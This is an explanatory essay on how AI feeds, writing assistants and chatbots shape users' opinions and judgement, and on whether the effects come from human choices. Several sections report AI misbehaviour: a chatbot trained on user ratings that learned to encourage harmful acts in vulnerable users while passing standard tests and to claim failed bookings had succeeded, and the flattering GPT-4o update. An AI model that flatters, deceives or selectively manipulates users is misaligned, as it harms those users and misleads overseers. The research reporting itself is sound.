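Those ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the user had typed, so someone already writing about loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is firmer evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote unaided, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and family.

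An assistant could therefore influence Ana without changing whether she thinks the charge would work or how much she cares about clean air. If its first suggestion mentions shopkeepers, she may write about them and leave out the children with asthma she had meant to mention. A survey a few minutes later might record an attitude based on the shopkeepers, and that attitude may not last.

### Changed wording and changed thought

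AI assistance also makes different people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, reviews several experiments on this. In one, by Padmakumar and He, writing with a language model made people's argumentative essays less varied. In another, by Doshi and Hauser, ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar. An analysis of 880,000 texts found that style converged and became simpler while the core content stayed the same.

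In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found changes in content as well. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them, chosen at random, to use a chatbot. About half of the 55 used it little or used it only for information and advice, and their essays resembled those of people without access. The rest of the 55 had it generate much of the text. Their essays were more alike, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without a chatbot. These heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as the other participants were.

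However, the heavy users had chosen to rely on the chatbot. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness might be more willing to let it write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it.

A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing how people and models revise the same drafts. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with an expert's comments on each and the student's own revision. They then had three commercial models revise the drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes of many different kinds, while the models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

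One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model's grammar edit changed this to a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the opposite. An author who failed to notice the change would have published an opinion she did not hold.

Changes in text can matter even if nobody's thinking changes, because other people act on what they read. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a major machine learning conference, where detection software classed 21% as AI-generated. They selected about 9,000 papers that had both a human-written and an AI-generated review. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. A reviewer who submits such a review is applying the model's standards to someone's work, even if her own are different.

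*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI help made writers seem more opinionated, more skilled and more like one another to readers. The finding that they seemed more opinionated appears to conflict with the neutral essays about money, but the two studies used different tasks and measures, so AI help may not push writing in the same direction everywhere. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their political views look more extreme, yet they routinely preferred the AI version to their own and said it reflected their views. If self-perception theory is right, endorsing an exaggerated version of their opinions could shift the opinions themselves toward that version, but the study compared texts and impressions and did not test this.

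The convergence has spread to speech. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, cite studies that found vocabulary typical of language models in academic writing and podcasts. They treat this as evidence that AI influences how people express themselves, and keep it separate from the question of whether people let AI make decisions for them. A podcaster can pick up a word from a chatbot without adopting the opinions it expresses.

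### How training on approval rewards agreement

The writing assistants in the experiments were biased because researchers made them so. Sycophancy can arise without anyone wanting it, through the way developers usually train chatbots:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes different replies to the same message, and people say which they prefer.
3. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these preferences as a score.
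4. The chatbot writes more replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The problem arises in the second step, because people like being told they are right. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which raters chose sycophantic answers over correct ones at significant rates. The records include only which reply raters preferred, not their reasons, so the reward model ends up rewarding agreement itself.

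The fourth step can turn raters' mild preference for flattery into a chatbot's strong tendency to flatter. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether her letter to the council is persuasive, and the chatbot initially flatters people who ask such questions 20% of the time. Suppose also that raters prefer the flattering reply to the honest one in 60% of comparisons. In a standard reward model, the difference between the two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the flattering one, ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.405.

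Training usually rewards a high score and penalizes moving away from the original model. In the chatbot that best balances the two, the original odds of flattery are multiplied by e^(0.405 ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.9, so the chatbot flatters about 65% of the time instead of 20%. A weaker penalty would raise the figure further.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier work often left unclear whether the learned reward, the training method or both were responsible. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the process just described.) The paper proposes a correction that stops training from making the model agree with users more, but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce.

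*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* is more pessimistic, arguing that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. That may be true of training that relies on preference data alone, but developers can add other rewards. In Ana's case, an extra 0.405 points for honesty would cancel flattery's advantage and keep flattery at 20%.

### Manipulating the users who reward it

Developers can also train models on the ratings users give in the app, such as a thumbs-up. A model usually has little information about paid raters, but a conversation reveals a good deal about the user who will rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot might learn from such ratings.

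Researchers repeatedly trained a small model from Meta, which already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Some of these users treated the chatbot as a therapist, told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage them. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user could not see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

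Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background information described these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no worse than before, because the tests did not include the cues that triggered the behaviour. The chatbot also targeted the 2% when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

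Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding conventional safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

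The researchers decided in advance how users would respond, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did with their simulated news readers, so the experiment does not measure how many real people reward harmful advice. It does show that a chatbot can learn to single out such people even when they are rare. The chatbot did not need to plan far ahead, unlike the recommender in Russell's example, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns.

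### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached real users in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

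OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it called this an early assessment. The contribution of the ratings is uncertain because neither statement reports a test that removed one change at a time.

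Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company decided to go ahead. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for the model discouraged the behaviour. User approval therefore counted in the model's favour both in training and in the decision to release it, even though measuring whether people like a chatbot is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

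OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Its statements describe the model's behaviour but include no measurements of whether users' beliefs or decisions changed during those few days.

### What agreement does to users' judgement

Experiments have since measured some of these effects. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read about a conflict and imagined themselves in it. In the other, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The table shows the differences between people who received sycophantic replies and people who received non-sycophantic ones, in points on the study's rating scales.

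| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Judging oneself to be in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which is closer to ordinary use. The study also measured what people intended to do, so we don't know how many apologies the chatbot prevented. And the change need not involve anyone's values, because someone may still believe that people should apologize when they are wrong but conclude that she wasn't wrong this time.

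The main finding of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is that, over time, agreeable AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. The paper compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking sides, because disagreement may have effects of its own that can make a comparison with a disagreeing chatbot misleading. Two of its studies also include a chatbot that challenges the user. If this finding holds, sycophancy could affect how people choose to spend their time as well as how they view a particular quarrel.

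Users' ratings give developers little reason to make chatbots more critical. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a deliberately objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But they exchanged about as many messages with the objective chatbot (3.57 per discussion, against 3.28). Training on ratings would therefore push a company towards sycophancy, but it would see little difference in message counts, at least within a single discussion.

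### Belief offloading

People who regularly ask a chatbot what to think may come to depend on it for their opinions. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) call this belief offloading, which they define as using an outside resource, deliberately or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. They distinguish it from ordinary cognitive offloading, such as saving a password on a computer, because a belief guides what a person goes on to think and do.

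Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions. The person must adopt the belief at least partly because of what the AI said, then reason or act on it, and continue to hold it and be guided by it afterwards. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot to help her word a message to her partner, and the chatbot adds that his behaviour was inconsiderate. If she comes to believe that he does not respect her, starts an argument over it and still interprets his behaviour that way months later, she has met all three conditions.

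If Ana instead asked for arguments on both sides and made up her own mind, Guingrich and colleagues would call it delegation. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because the first condition can hold even when a person feels she reached the belief on her own. The co-writing experiments suggest that this happens, since most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them.

Belief offloading is a theory, and the paper presents no data on how often it happens. The co-writing experiments support only the first condition. The software changed participants' attitudes, but nobody checked whether they acted on those attitudes months later. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno similarly conclude that there is insufficient evidence that people widely base important decisions on AI advice without much checking, because most of the studies they review measured willingness to use AI or self-reported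 use.

People have always taken beliefs from doctors, newspapers and friends. Guingrich and colleagues think chatbots differ because they generate and frame beliefs instead of passing on ones that somebody holds. A more practical difference is that millions of people consult the same few chatbots, so one change to a model could influence many people in the same direction.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

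In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic looked for signs of such dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used automated classification to identify "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's view of reality, lead to value judgements that were not really the user's own, or prompt actions at odds with the user's values.

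About 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for distorting value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorting actions. These rates are low, but a service that handled 100 million conversations a week would have about 77,000 with severe potential to distort users' view of reality. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some, Claude confirmed users' belief that others were persecuting them, or passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's description. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

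Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential higher than others, as we would expect if people reward agreement. Such conversations also became more common over the period studied. Changes in the model, its users, or the problems they brought to it might explain the increase, but the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The rates measure the risk of harm as judged from transcripts, not harm itself. A transcript rarely shows what someone believed beforehand or did afterwards, and a user who seems to accept a harsh judgment of her partner may have already reached it on her own. There was no comparison group of similar people who talked to a friend or to nobody. The rates also count conversations rather than people, so they don't show whether many users had one such conversation or a few users had many.

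## The argument that the effects come from human choices of what to automate

Someone can accept every effect measured so far and still deny that AI deserves the blame. A company decided that software should choose Ana's news, and it made clicks the objective. If Ana now thinks worse of her political opponents, the reason on this view is the company's decision, and the software only carried it out. The human-choice argument has four steps:

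1. People chose the system's task and objective.
2. They could have chosen differently.
3. A different choice would have had a different effect on users.
4. Therefore the effect is due to their choice.

Nobody seriously doubts that people decide what to automate. Whether they had real alternatives depends partly on their competitors, because a company that stops chasing engagement may lose users to one that continues. Experiments are needed to show whether a different choice would have changed the effect. Even if people had real alternatives and a different choice would have changed the effect, it may not follow that the effect is due to their choices in all three senses of "due to": cause, intention and responsibility.

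### Which people chose

People who argue this way agree that humans are behind the effects, but they disagree about which humans.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the view that tools are neutral with the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill". On this view, praise and blame go to whoever uses the tool. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, gives other examples of it. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry pointed out that GPS, invented to launch nuclear missiles, now helps deliver pizzas. The hammer comparison fits a feed badly because a feed, unlike a hammer, has two kinds of user at once. A reader uses it to read the news, while the company uses it to hold the reader's attention and sell advertising.

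Others hold the builders responsible. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They objected that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" credited software with an agency it lacks. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They called the race to build larger models "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and wanted regulation to constrain those decisions.

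The economist Maximilian Kasy focuses more specifically on who chooses an AI system's objective. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) defines AI as systems that maximize a measurable objective. Kasy thinks most controversies arise because people want different things and only those who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy that AI needs get to set the objective. Critics often complain instead that a system maximizes badly, for example that a feed chases clicks when it ought to seek longer-term engagement. Kasy's remedy is to give the people affected a say in the objective. In a review of Kasy's book, Autor (2026) adds that citizens don't need a computer science degree to judge what a system maximizes, what data it uses and which choices it selects among.

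The AI researcher François Chollet sums up his 2018 essay, *What Worries Me About AI*, as advice to developers to stop using AI to manipulate their users and instead give users AI as a tool for gaining more control over their own circumstances. Ana's feed would then pursue a goal she had set.

Daron Acemoglu, another economist, examines the earlier decision of which technologies to develop. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that technical progress has no fixed direction. Companies can put their research into machines that replace workers or machines that make workers more capable, and the outcome depends on who has the power to decide.

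The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the decisive choices come after AI is developed. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Many steps separate a more capable model from a change in society, so individuals, organizations and governments have many chances to intervene.

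Saying that an effect came from human choices does not yet tell anyone what to change, because these views point to different choices. If Ana has become hostile after a year on her feed, Pitt's view points to how she and the company used the feed, Kasy's to the feed's objective, and Acemoglu's to the funding of research years earlier.

Kasy's focus on the objective suits feeds better than some other systems. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, the score predicted default, as its makers intended, but participants still became more cautious. Kasy could reply that the objective was still at fault, since a score for how much a family would gain from insulating its house might have drawn attention to need instead of risk, but nobody has tested this. *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, a review of Kasy's book, notes that the book is mainly about systems that predict and leaves open how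 the argument applies to AI that generates text or acts for its users. A chatbot's training has an objective, but what it tells Ana also depends on the instructions a company has added and on what she asks.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In Hackenburg and colleagues' latest experiments, AI out-argued elite debaters and raised more money than professional fundraisers. Giving to charity is not clearly against one's interests, so this does not refute the prediction, but it makes the comparison with ordinary tools harder to defend.

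### Whether a tool can have values built into it

Pitt's claim that tools are neutral is the version of this argument that philosophers have objected to most. Much of the debate is about some bridges on Long Island, New York.

In a 1980 essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that physical objects can have politics. As an example, he said the planner Robert Moses had made the bridges over Long Island's parkways unusually low so that buses could not pass under them, which kept people who relied on public transport, many of them Black, away from the beaches.

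Pitt replies, in Miller's reconstruction (*Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, 2021), that if an object contained values, we should be able to find them in it. A drawing of the bridge gives both its height above the road and the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asks why one number should count as Moses's racism and the other should not. On this view, the racism was in Moses and not in the bridge, which is only brick and stone.

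Miller answers that values can be effective because people fail to notice them. A law that kept Black bus passengers off the beach would probably have provoked opposition, but few people look at a bridge and wonder who can't get under it. To identify such values, Miller proposes that an object embodies a value if it performs a function that involves that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. A bar across a city bench that stops homeless people from lying down might meet these conditions.

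Historians have disputed Winner's account of the bridges. Heyndels points out that this need not matter, because Pitt claims that objects *cannot* embody values, and one possible case is enough to refute that. But a possible case does not show that any particular feed or chatbot embodies a value.

A feed that counts one share as five clicks may favour angry posts, but the weighting also has an innocent justification, since people share what they find important. The feed therefore does not meet Miller's conditions for embodying hostility. Miller offers these conditions as sufficient but not necessary for embodying a value, so failing to meet them does not show that the feed is neutral.

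The philosophers of technology Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes base their account on what designers intend. Their main example is a sea dike, whose function of keeping out floods can hardly be separated from the value of safety. The account works well for dikes, but it has the awkward implication that a feed designed only to hold people's attention does not embody hostility, however hostile its users become.

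Winner saw no ill intent in some of his own examples, such as the tomato harvester. University of California researchers developed the machine, which only large farms could afford, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Heyndels extends the idea of embodied values to such cases. A camera that Hewlett-Packard sold in 2009 followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Heyndels argues that a product like this goes against fairness because it contributes to inequality, whatever its makers intended.

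Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reject the idea of putting values into AI. They argue that values are what people consider important and keep reinterpreting, whereas code is a series of zeros and ones. In their view, a system's effects come from the code together with the people and institutions around it, but the values remain in the people.

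Whichever side is right, this debate weakens the human-choice argument less than it might seem. Winner's bridges are an example of human choice, because Moses chose their height. Heyndels, who rejects the view that technology is neutral, still holds that only people can be responsible. The bridges do count against the idea that only the user's choice matters, because a low bridge keeps excluding buses long after its designer has died, even though the drivers on the parkway exclude nobody. X's algorithm had a milder effect of this kind. It led people to follow activists, who stayed in their feeds after they switched the algorithm off.

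Whether a system embodies a value is also a separate question from whether it changes a user's values. A feed could embody its owner's desire for profit without changing how public-spirited Ana is.

### Determinism and social construction

Technological determinism is the view most directly opposed to the human-choice argument. It holds that technology develops according to its own logic, whatever people want, and then determines how they live. In 1847 Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. A determinist would expect feeds to have been ranked by engagement sooner or later, with the same effect on users, whoever ran the company.

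Winner did not go this far, but he thought that some technologies leave people little room for choice. As long as atomic bombs exist, for instance, someone has to keep them under a strict chain of command. He thought that people can choose among designs for most technologies, but that these choices become hard to reverse once the equipment is in place.

The opposite approach is the social construction of technology, which Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out in 1984. Their best-known case is the bicycle. In the 1870s and 1880s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, but many women and older men considered it dangerous. Inventors produced many different machines to meet these conflicting demands. The air-filled tyre was originally meant to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists laughed at it until it started winning races. The low bicycle with two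 equal wheels became standard after these groups accepted it as an answer to their different problems. Its success was not inevitable, because people first had to settle what made one bicycle better than another.

Feeds also serve groups with different demands. Advertisers want attention, politicians want an audience, and Ana wants to know what her friends are doing. Ranking by engagement may have become standard because it suited the groups with the most influence over the platforms. This kind of history supports the claim that people had alternatives. But as Winner complained in 1993, researchers who study social construction explain how a technology came about and rarely examine how it affects people afterwards.

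Narayanan and Kapoor reject determinism, partly because the social effects of technology are hard to predict. Their guide gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 forecast AI's development up to 2026. His technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about society were mostly wrong, even about the direction of change. This suggests that technical progress alone does not determine the social outcome. The example is not conclusive, because an outcome can be determined and still be unpredictable, like the weather.

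### Changing the decision and keeping the technology

Experiments provide better evidence than forecasts because they can change a human decision while keeping the technology the same. Costello and colleagues could make the same chatbot argue for or against a conspiracy theory, and Piccardi and colleagues could make people feel warmer or colder towards the other party by re-ranking posts on the same platform. Determinists who expect chatbots to mislead or feeds to polarize, whatever people decide, cannot explain these results well.

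The evidence is strongest for decisions that somebody can easily reverse, such as a line of instructions or the weight given to hostile posts. It is weaker where no such decision has been identified. For example, people who used Rahman and colleagues' chatbots briefly gave more priority to personal goals, even though the chatbots had neutral instructions. If the chatbots were responsible, some decision about their training may have mattered, but nobody has identified it, so it is still a guess that a different choice would have prevented the shift.

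Even in the conspiracy experiments, the instruction about which side to argue explains only part of the effect. How much the chatbot changed people's minds also depended on how well it could argue. A weaker program with the same instruction might have persuaded hardly anyone.

### Grok in May 2025

A 2025 incident on X raised the question of whose choices steer a chatbot. X users can summon Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, by mentioning it in a post. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory that white people in South Africa are being systematically killed, in replies to questions about unrelated topics such as baseball. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims about the country.

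The next day xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization early on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its policies and bypassed its usual review. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten the review process and monitor the chatbot around the clock. It did not name the person who made the change.

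According to xAI, Grok's underlying model, training and task stayed the same, and only its standing instructions, which are part of the default settings, changed. A person therefore caused the replies, and evidently intended Grok to take a particular position on South Africa. That person probably didn't intend Grok to raise the subject in conversations about baseball, since this made the change obvious within hours.

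The person who edited the instructions shares responsibility with whoever at xAI set up, or failed to improve, a process that let one employee change what the chatbot told the public. The users had the least to do with it, because they had asked Grok about something else.

Kasy thinks an owner's values enter a language model most explicitly during its training on human feedback. Kasy's example is also Grok, which turned towards far-right and antisemitic posts. But when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI again blamed instructions and code outside the model. If xAI is right, an owner can change a model's politics by editing a few sentences, which takes far less time and money than retraining it.

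Nobody measured whether the replies in May changed anyone's mind, so the incident is good evidence only about who can change what a chatbot says. Velez and colleagues' experiment suggests that any effect on readers was small, since eight weeks of brief remarks about universal basic income barely changed people's attitudes.

### Why the software is also a cause

The human-choice argument counts a choice as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Ana would not have become more hostile if the company had not made engagement the objective, so that choice was a cause. The software was also a cause by this test, because she would not have become more hostile if it had been unable to predict what would engage her.

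The question of how much the company's objective and its software each contributed may have no answer. Suppose that Ana's rating of the other party falls by two degrees if the company wants engagement and has software that can predict it, and does not fall at all if either is missing. Removing either the objective or the software would then prevent the whole fall. If we credited each with the fall its removal would prevent, the contributions would add up to four degrees, twice the actual effect.

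If two companies use the same software and only the one that seeks engagement makes its users hostile, the companies' different objectives explain the difference. A newspaper editor in 1950 might have wanted attention just as much as the engagement-seeking company, but had to print the same front page for everyone. The company can use its software to find out what angers each user and show it only to that user. In this comparison the motive is the same, so the software explains the difference. Someone who says that AI changes people and someone who says that companies do may be making different comparisons.

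A defender of the human-choice argument could answer that people also made the software, so everything about it results from their decisions. This keeps the conclusion but makes it uninformative, because if every property of a machine counts as someone's choice just because someone built the machine, the argument would apply equally to bicycles and bombs, and no experiment could count against it.

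People's decisions also don't account for every difference in what software does. Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted program learned to give up points for later gains in three training runs but not in the other two, although the researchers had made the same decisions each time. They could have chosen a more reliable training method, so their choice helps explain why the program could learn to do this, but not why it learned to in only some of the runs.

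The test can also fail in the opposite direction. If a rival would have launched an equally divisive feed the next week, Ana would have become hostile anyway, and the company could say that its decision made no difference. An arsonist could make the same excuse if another arsonist had been waiting to start the fire. The company still produced the effect, even though changing its decision alone would not have spared Ana.

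The argument can therefore show that a human choice was one cause of an effect, but not that the choice caused it instead of the AI. To make the argument useful, its proponents also have to specify what was decided, who decided it, what alternative was available at the time, and what effect that alternative would have had.

### Effects that nobody chose

Some effects come from many decisions, none of which was meant to produce them. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss research by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker on an explicitly gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and technology. The social network that carried it still showed it to fewer women than men.

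The network auctioned each advertising space when a user opened a page. Software compared how much each advertiser was willing to pay and how likely the user was to click on its advertisement. Advertisers of consumer products particularly wanted to reach younger women, so showing them any advertisement cost more.

Suppose the employer offers up to €0.60 for each person, and a clothing company offers €0.80 for a young woman and €0.40 for a young man. If both advertisements are equally likely to attract a click, the network shows the employer's advertisement only to the young men, even though the employer wanted to reach everyone. The clothing company wanted to sell clothes, the network wanted the best price, and the code contains no preference for men.

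Several human choices still explain why fewer women saw the employer's ad. The result would have been different if the network had sold the spaces differently, the clothing company had bid less, or the employer had bid more for women. But nobody chose that result, and the same may be true of X, where the shift towards conservative opinions looks like a by-product of ranking by engagement.

The usual reply is that negligence is still a choice, because a company that releases a product to millions of people without checking how it affects them has decided not to check. Heyndels makes this point more carefully, arguing that some ignorance is culpable and that people who create new technologies for wide use have a heavy responsibility to assess the possible harm.

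Ignorance is more culpable when the problem was easier to discover. The network could have discovered the problem with the job advertisement by counting the men and women who saw it. Chatbot sycophancy is a less clear case, because its harmful effects surprised most observers, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide. But OpenAI had less excuse when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o, because some of its testers had already felt uneasy.

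An agency that gave its loan officers risk scores would have had more excuse for missing such an effect. In Green and Chen's experiment, lower estimates of risk offset the extra caution, so an official watching the rejection rate would have seen nothing unusual. The researchers detected the caution by comparing decisions at the same estimated risk, which an agency would not normally have a reason to do.

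But negligence is not always a choice. An engineer who considers a test and skips it to save a week has made a choice, but we may also blame an engineer who never thought of the test and so made no choice about it. The reply therefore shows that people can be responsible for effects they did not intend, but some of that responsibility does not depend on choice.

### Three systems compared

The table applies these distinctions to X's feed, to a loan office that uses risk scores like Green and Chen's, and to a chatbot instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory, as in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

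| | Feed | Risk score | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | More conservative views on current issues | More caution at the same estimated risk | Stronger belief in the theory |
| Task | Choosing posts | Estimating the risk of default | Discussing the theory |
| Objective | Engagement | Accurate prediction | Persuasion, set by the instruction |
| Training | Users' past responses | Past loans | Text and human feedback, which can teach refusal |
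| Default settings | Algorithm on | Score shown with the application | Developer's safeguards |
| Use | Scrolling and following accounts | Deciding how much risk to accept | Reading and answering |
| Did a choice cause the effect? | Yes: turning the algorithm on | Yes: showing the score | Yes: telling it to argue for the theory |
| Did anyone intend it? | No sign of it | No | Yes |
| Who is responsible? | Mainly the company, if it could have found out | The agency, once it has reason to check | Whoever gave the instruction, and a developer who made misuse easy |

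A human choice was a cause in all three cases, but this is the weakest of the three senses in which an effect can come from human choices. Only the chatbot's effect was intended, so anyone who studies AI's influence by looking for manipulators would miss the other two cases. Responsibility is clearest for the chatbot and least clear for the risk score, where the harm is hardest to see.

The decisions also differ in how easily anyone can change them. Without changing the software, an agency could ask its officials to record a judgement before they see the score, as the child welfare office in Colorado did. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.2, and every user then gets the safer version. Ana controls only her own use of the feed, and switching off the algorithm may not undo the effect it has already had on her.

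## Competition, dependence and the limits of human choice

The human-choice argument depends on the assumption that people could have chosen differently and that this would have changed the effect. This can be true of a group even if no member could have changed the effect alone, because each company or user chooses in a situation that others' choices have created. The argument also starts from people's choices, although AI systems influence the people who make them.

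### Sensible choices with a bad result

Suppose two social media companies can each rank posts either by engagement or by what users say they want to see. If both go by what users say, each earns €10 million a month. If only one switches to engagement, it takes part of its rival's audience and earns €12 million, while the rival earns €6 million. If both switch, neither takes audience from the other, some advertisers leave because of the angry posts this ranking promotes, and each company earns €8 million. Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each company earns more by ranking by engagement, whatever its rival does, so both do so and each earns €8 million instead of €10 million.

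A company that changes its feed alone may lose part of its audience to competitors. When Meta gave some users a chronological feed, they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. But the redesigned feeds that Stray and colleagues tested slightly increased the time people spent on X. If a company can make its feed less divisive without losing its audience, competition doesn't explain why the company keeps the old one.

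Users can face the same difficulty. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes how navigation apps in 2017 sent drivers from congested highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. Each driver had good reason to follow the suggestion, but together they blocked the narrow streets so badly that residents could not get out of their driveways. The paper also cites a simulation in which navigation services could lengthen journeys and raise emissions once enough drivers used them.

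### Leaving alone and leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how far students use social media only because others do. They asked American college students for the least money they would accept to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer would draw an offer at random, and that a selected student would receive that offer if it was at least as high as the sum she had named. Naming a higher sum would not raise her payment, and could make her miss an offer she would have liked.

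The researchers then described a mass deactivation that would happen if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Students said how much they would want to be paid to leave once the other participants had also received an offer to leave. Finally, they chose between keeping things as they were and having every participant, including themselves, leave. The table shows the average answers of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

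| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would want $55 | Would want $47 |
| Leaving after the others have received an offer to leave | Would want $39 | Would want $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share of users who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a trap, in which people use a product they would prefer not to exist because being without it while others have it is worse. By their figures, the average user is an estimated $24 worse off when everyone on campus uses TikTok than when no one does. Quitting while everyone else stayed would leave that user another $55 worse off, for a total of $79. Students who did not use TikTok said they would pay an average of $65 to have the others leave, which is reasonably close to that total.

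The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The median TikTok user would pay $10 for everyone to leave the platform, but the median Instagram user would want $10 in compensation, and a small majority of Instagram users did not want it gone. Students who answered the same questions about navigation apps clearly wanted to keep them, so dislike of technology companies or confusion about the questions probably doesn't explain the results.

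In the study, 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined may like the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who declined said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. The researchers did not recruit enough students, so the mass deactivation never happened. Participants in the Instagram experiment estimated, on average, about a 45% chance that it would happen, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less.

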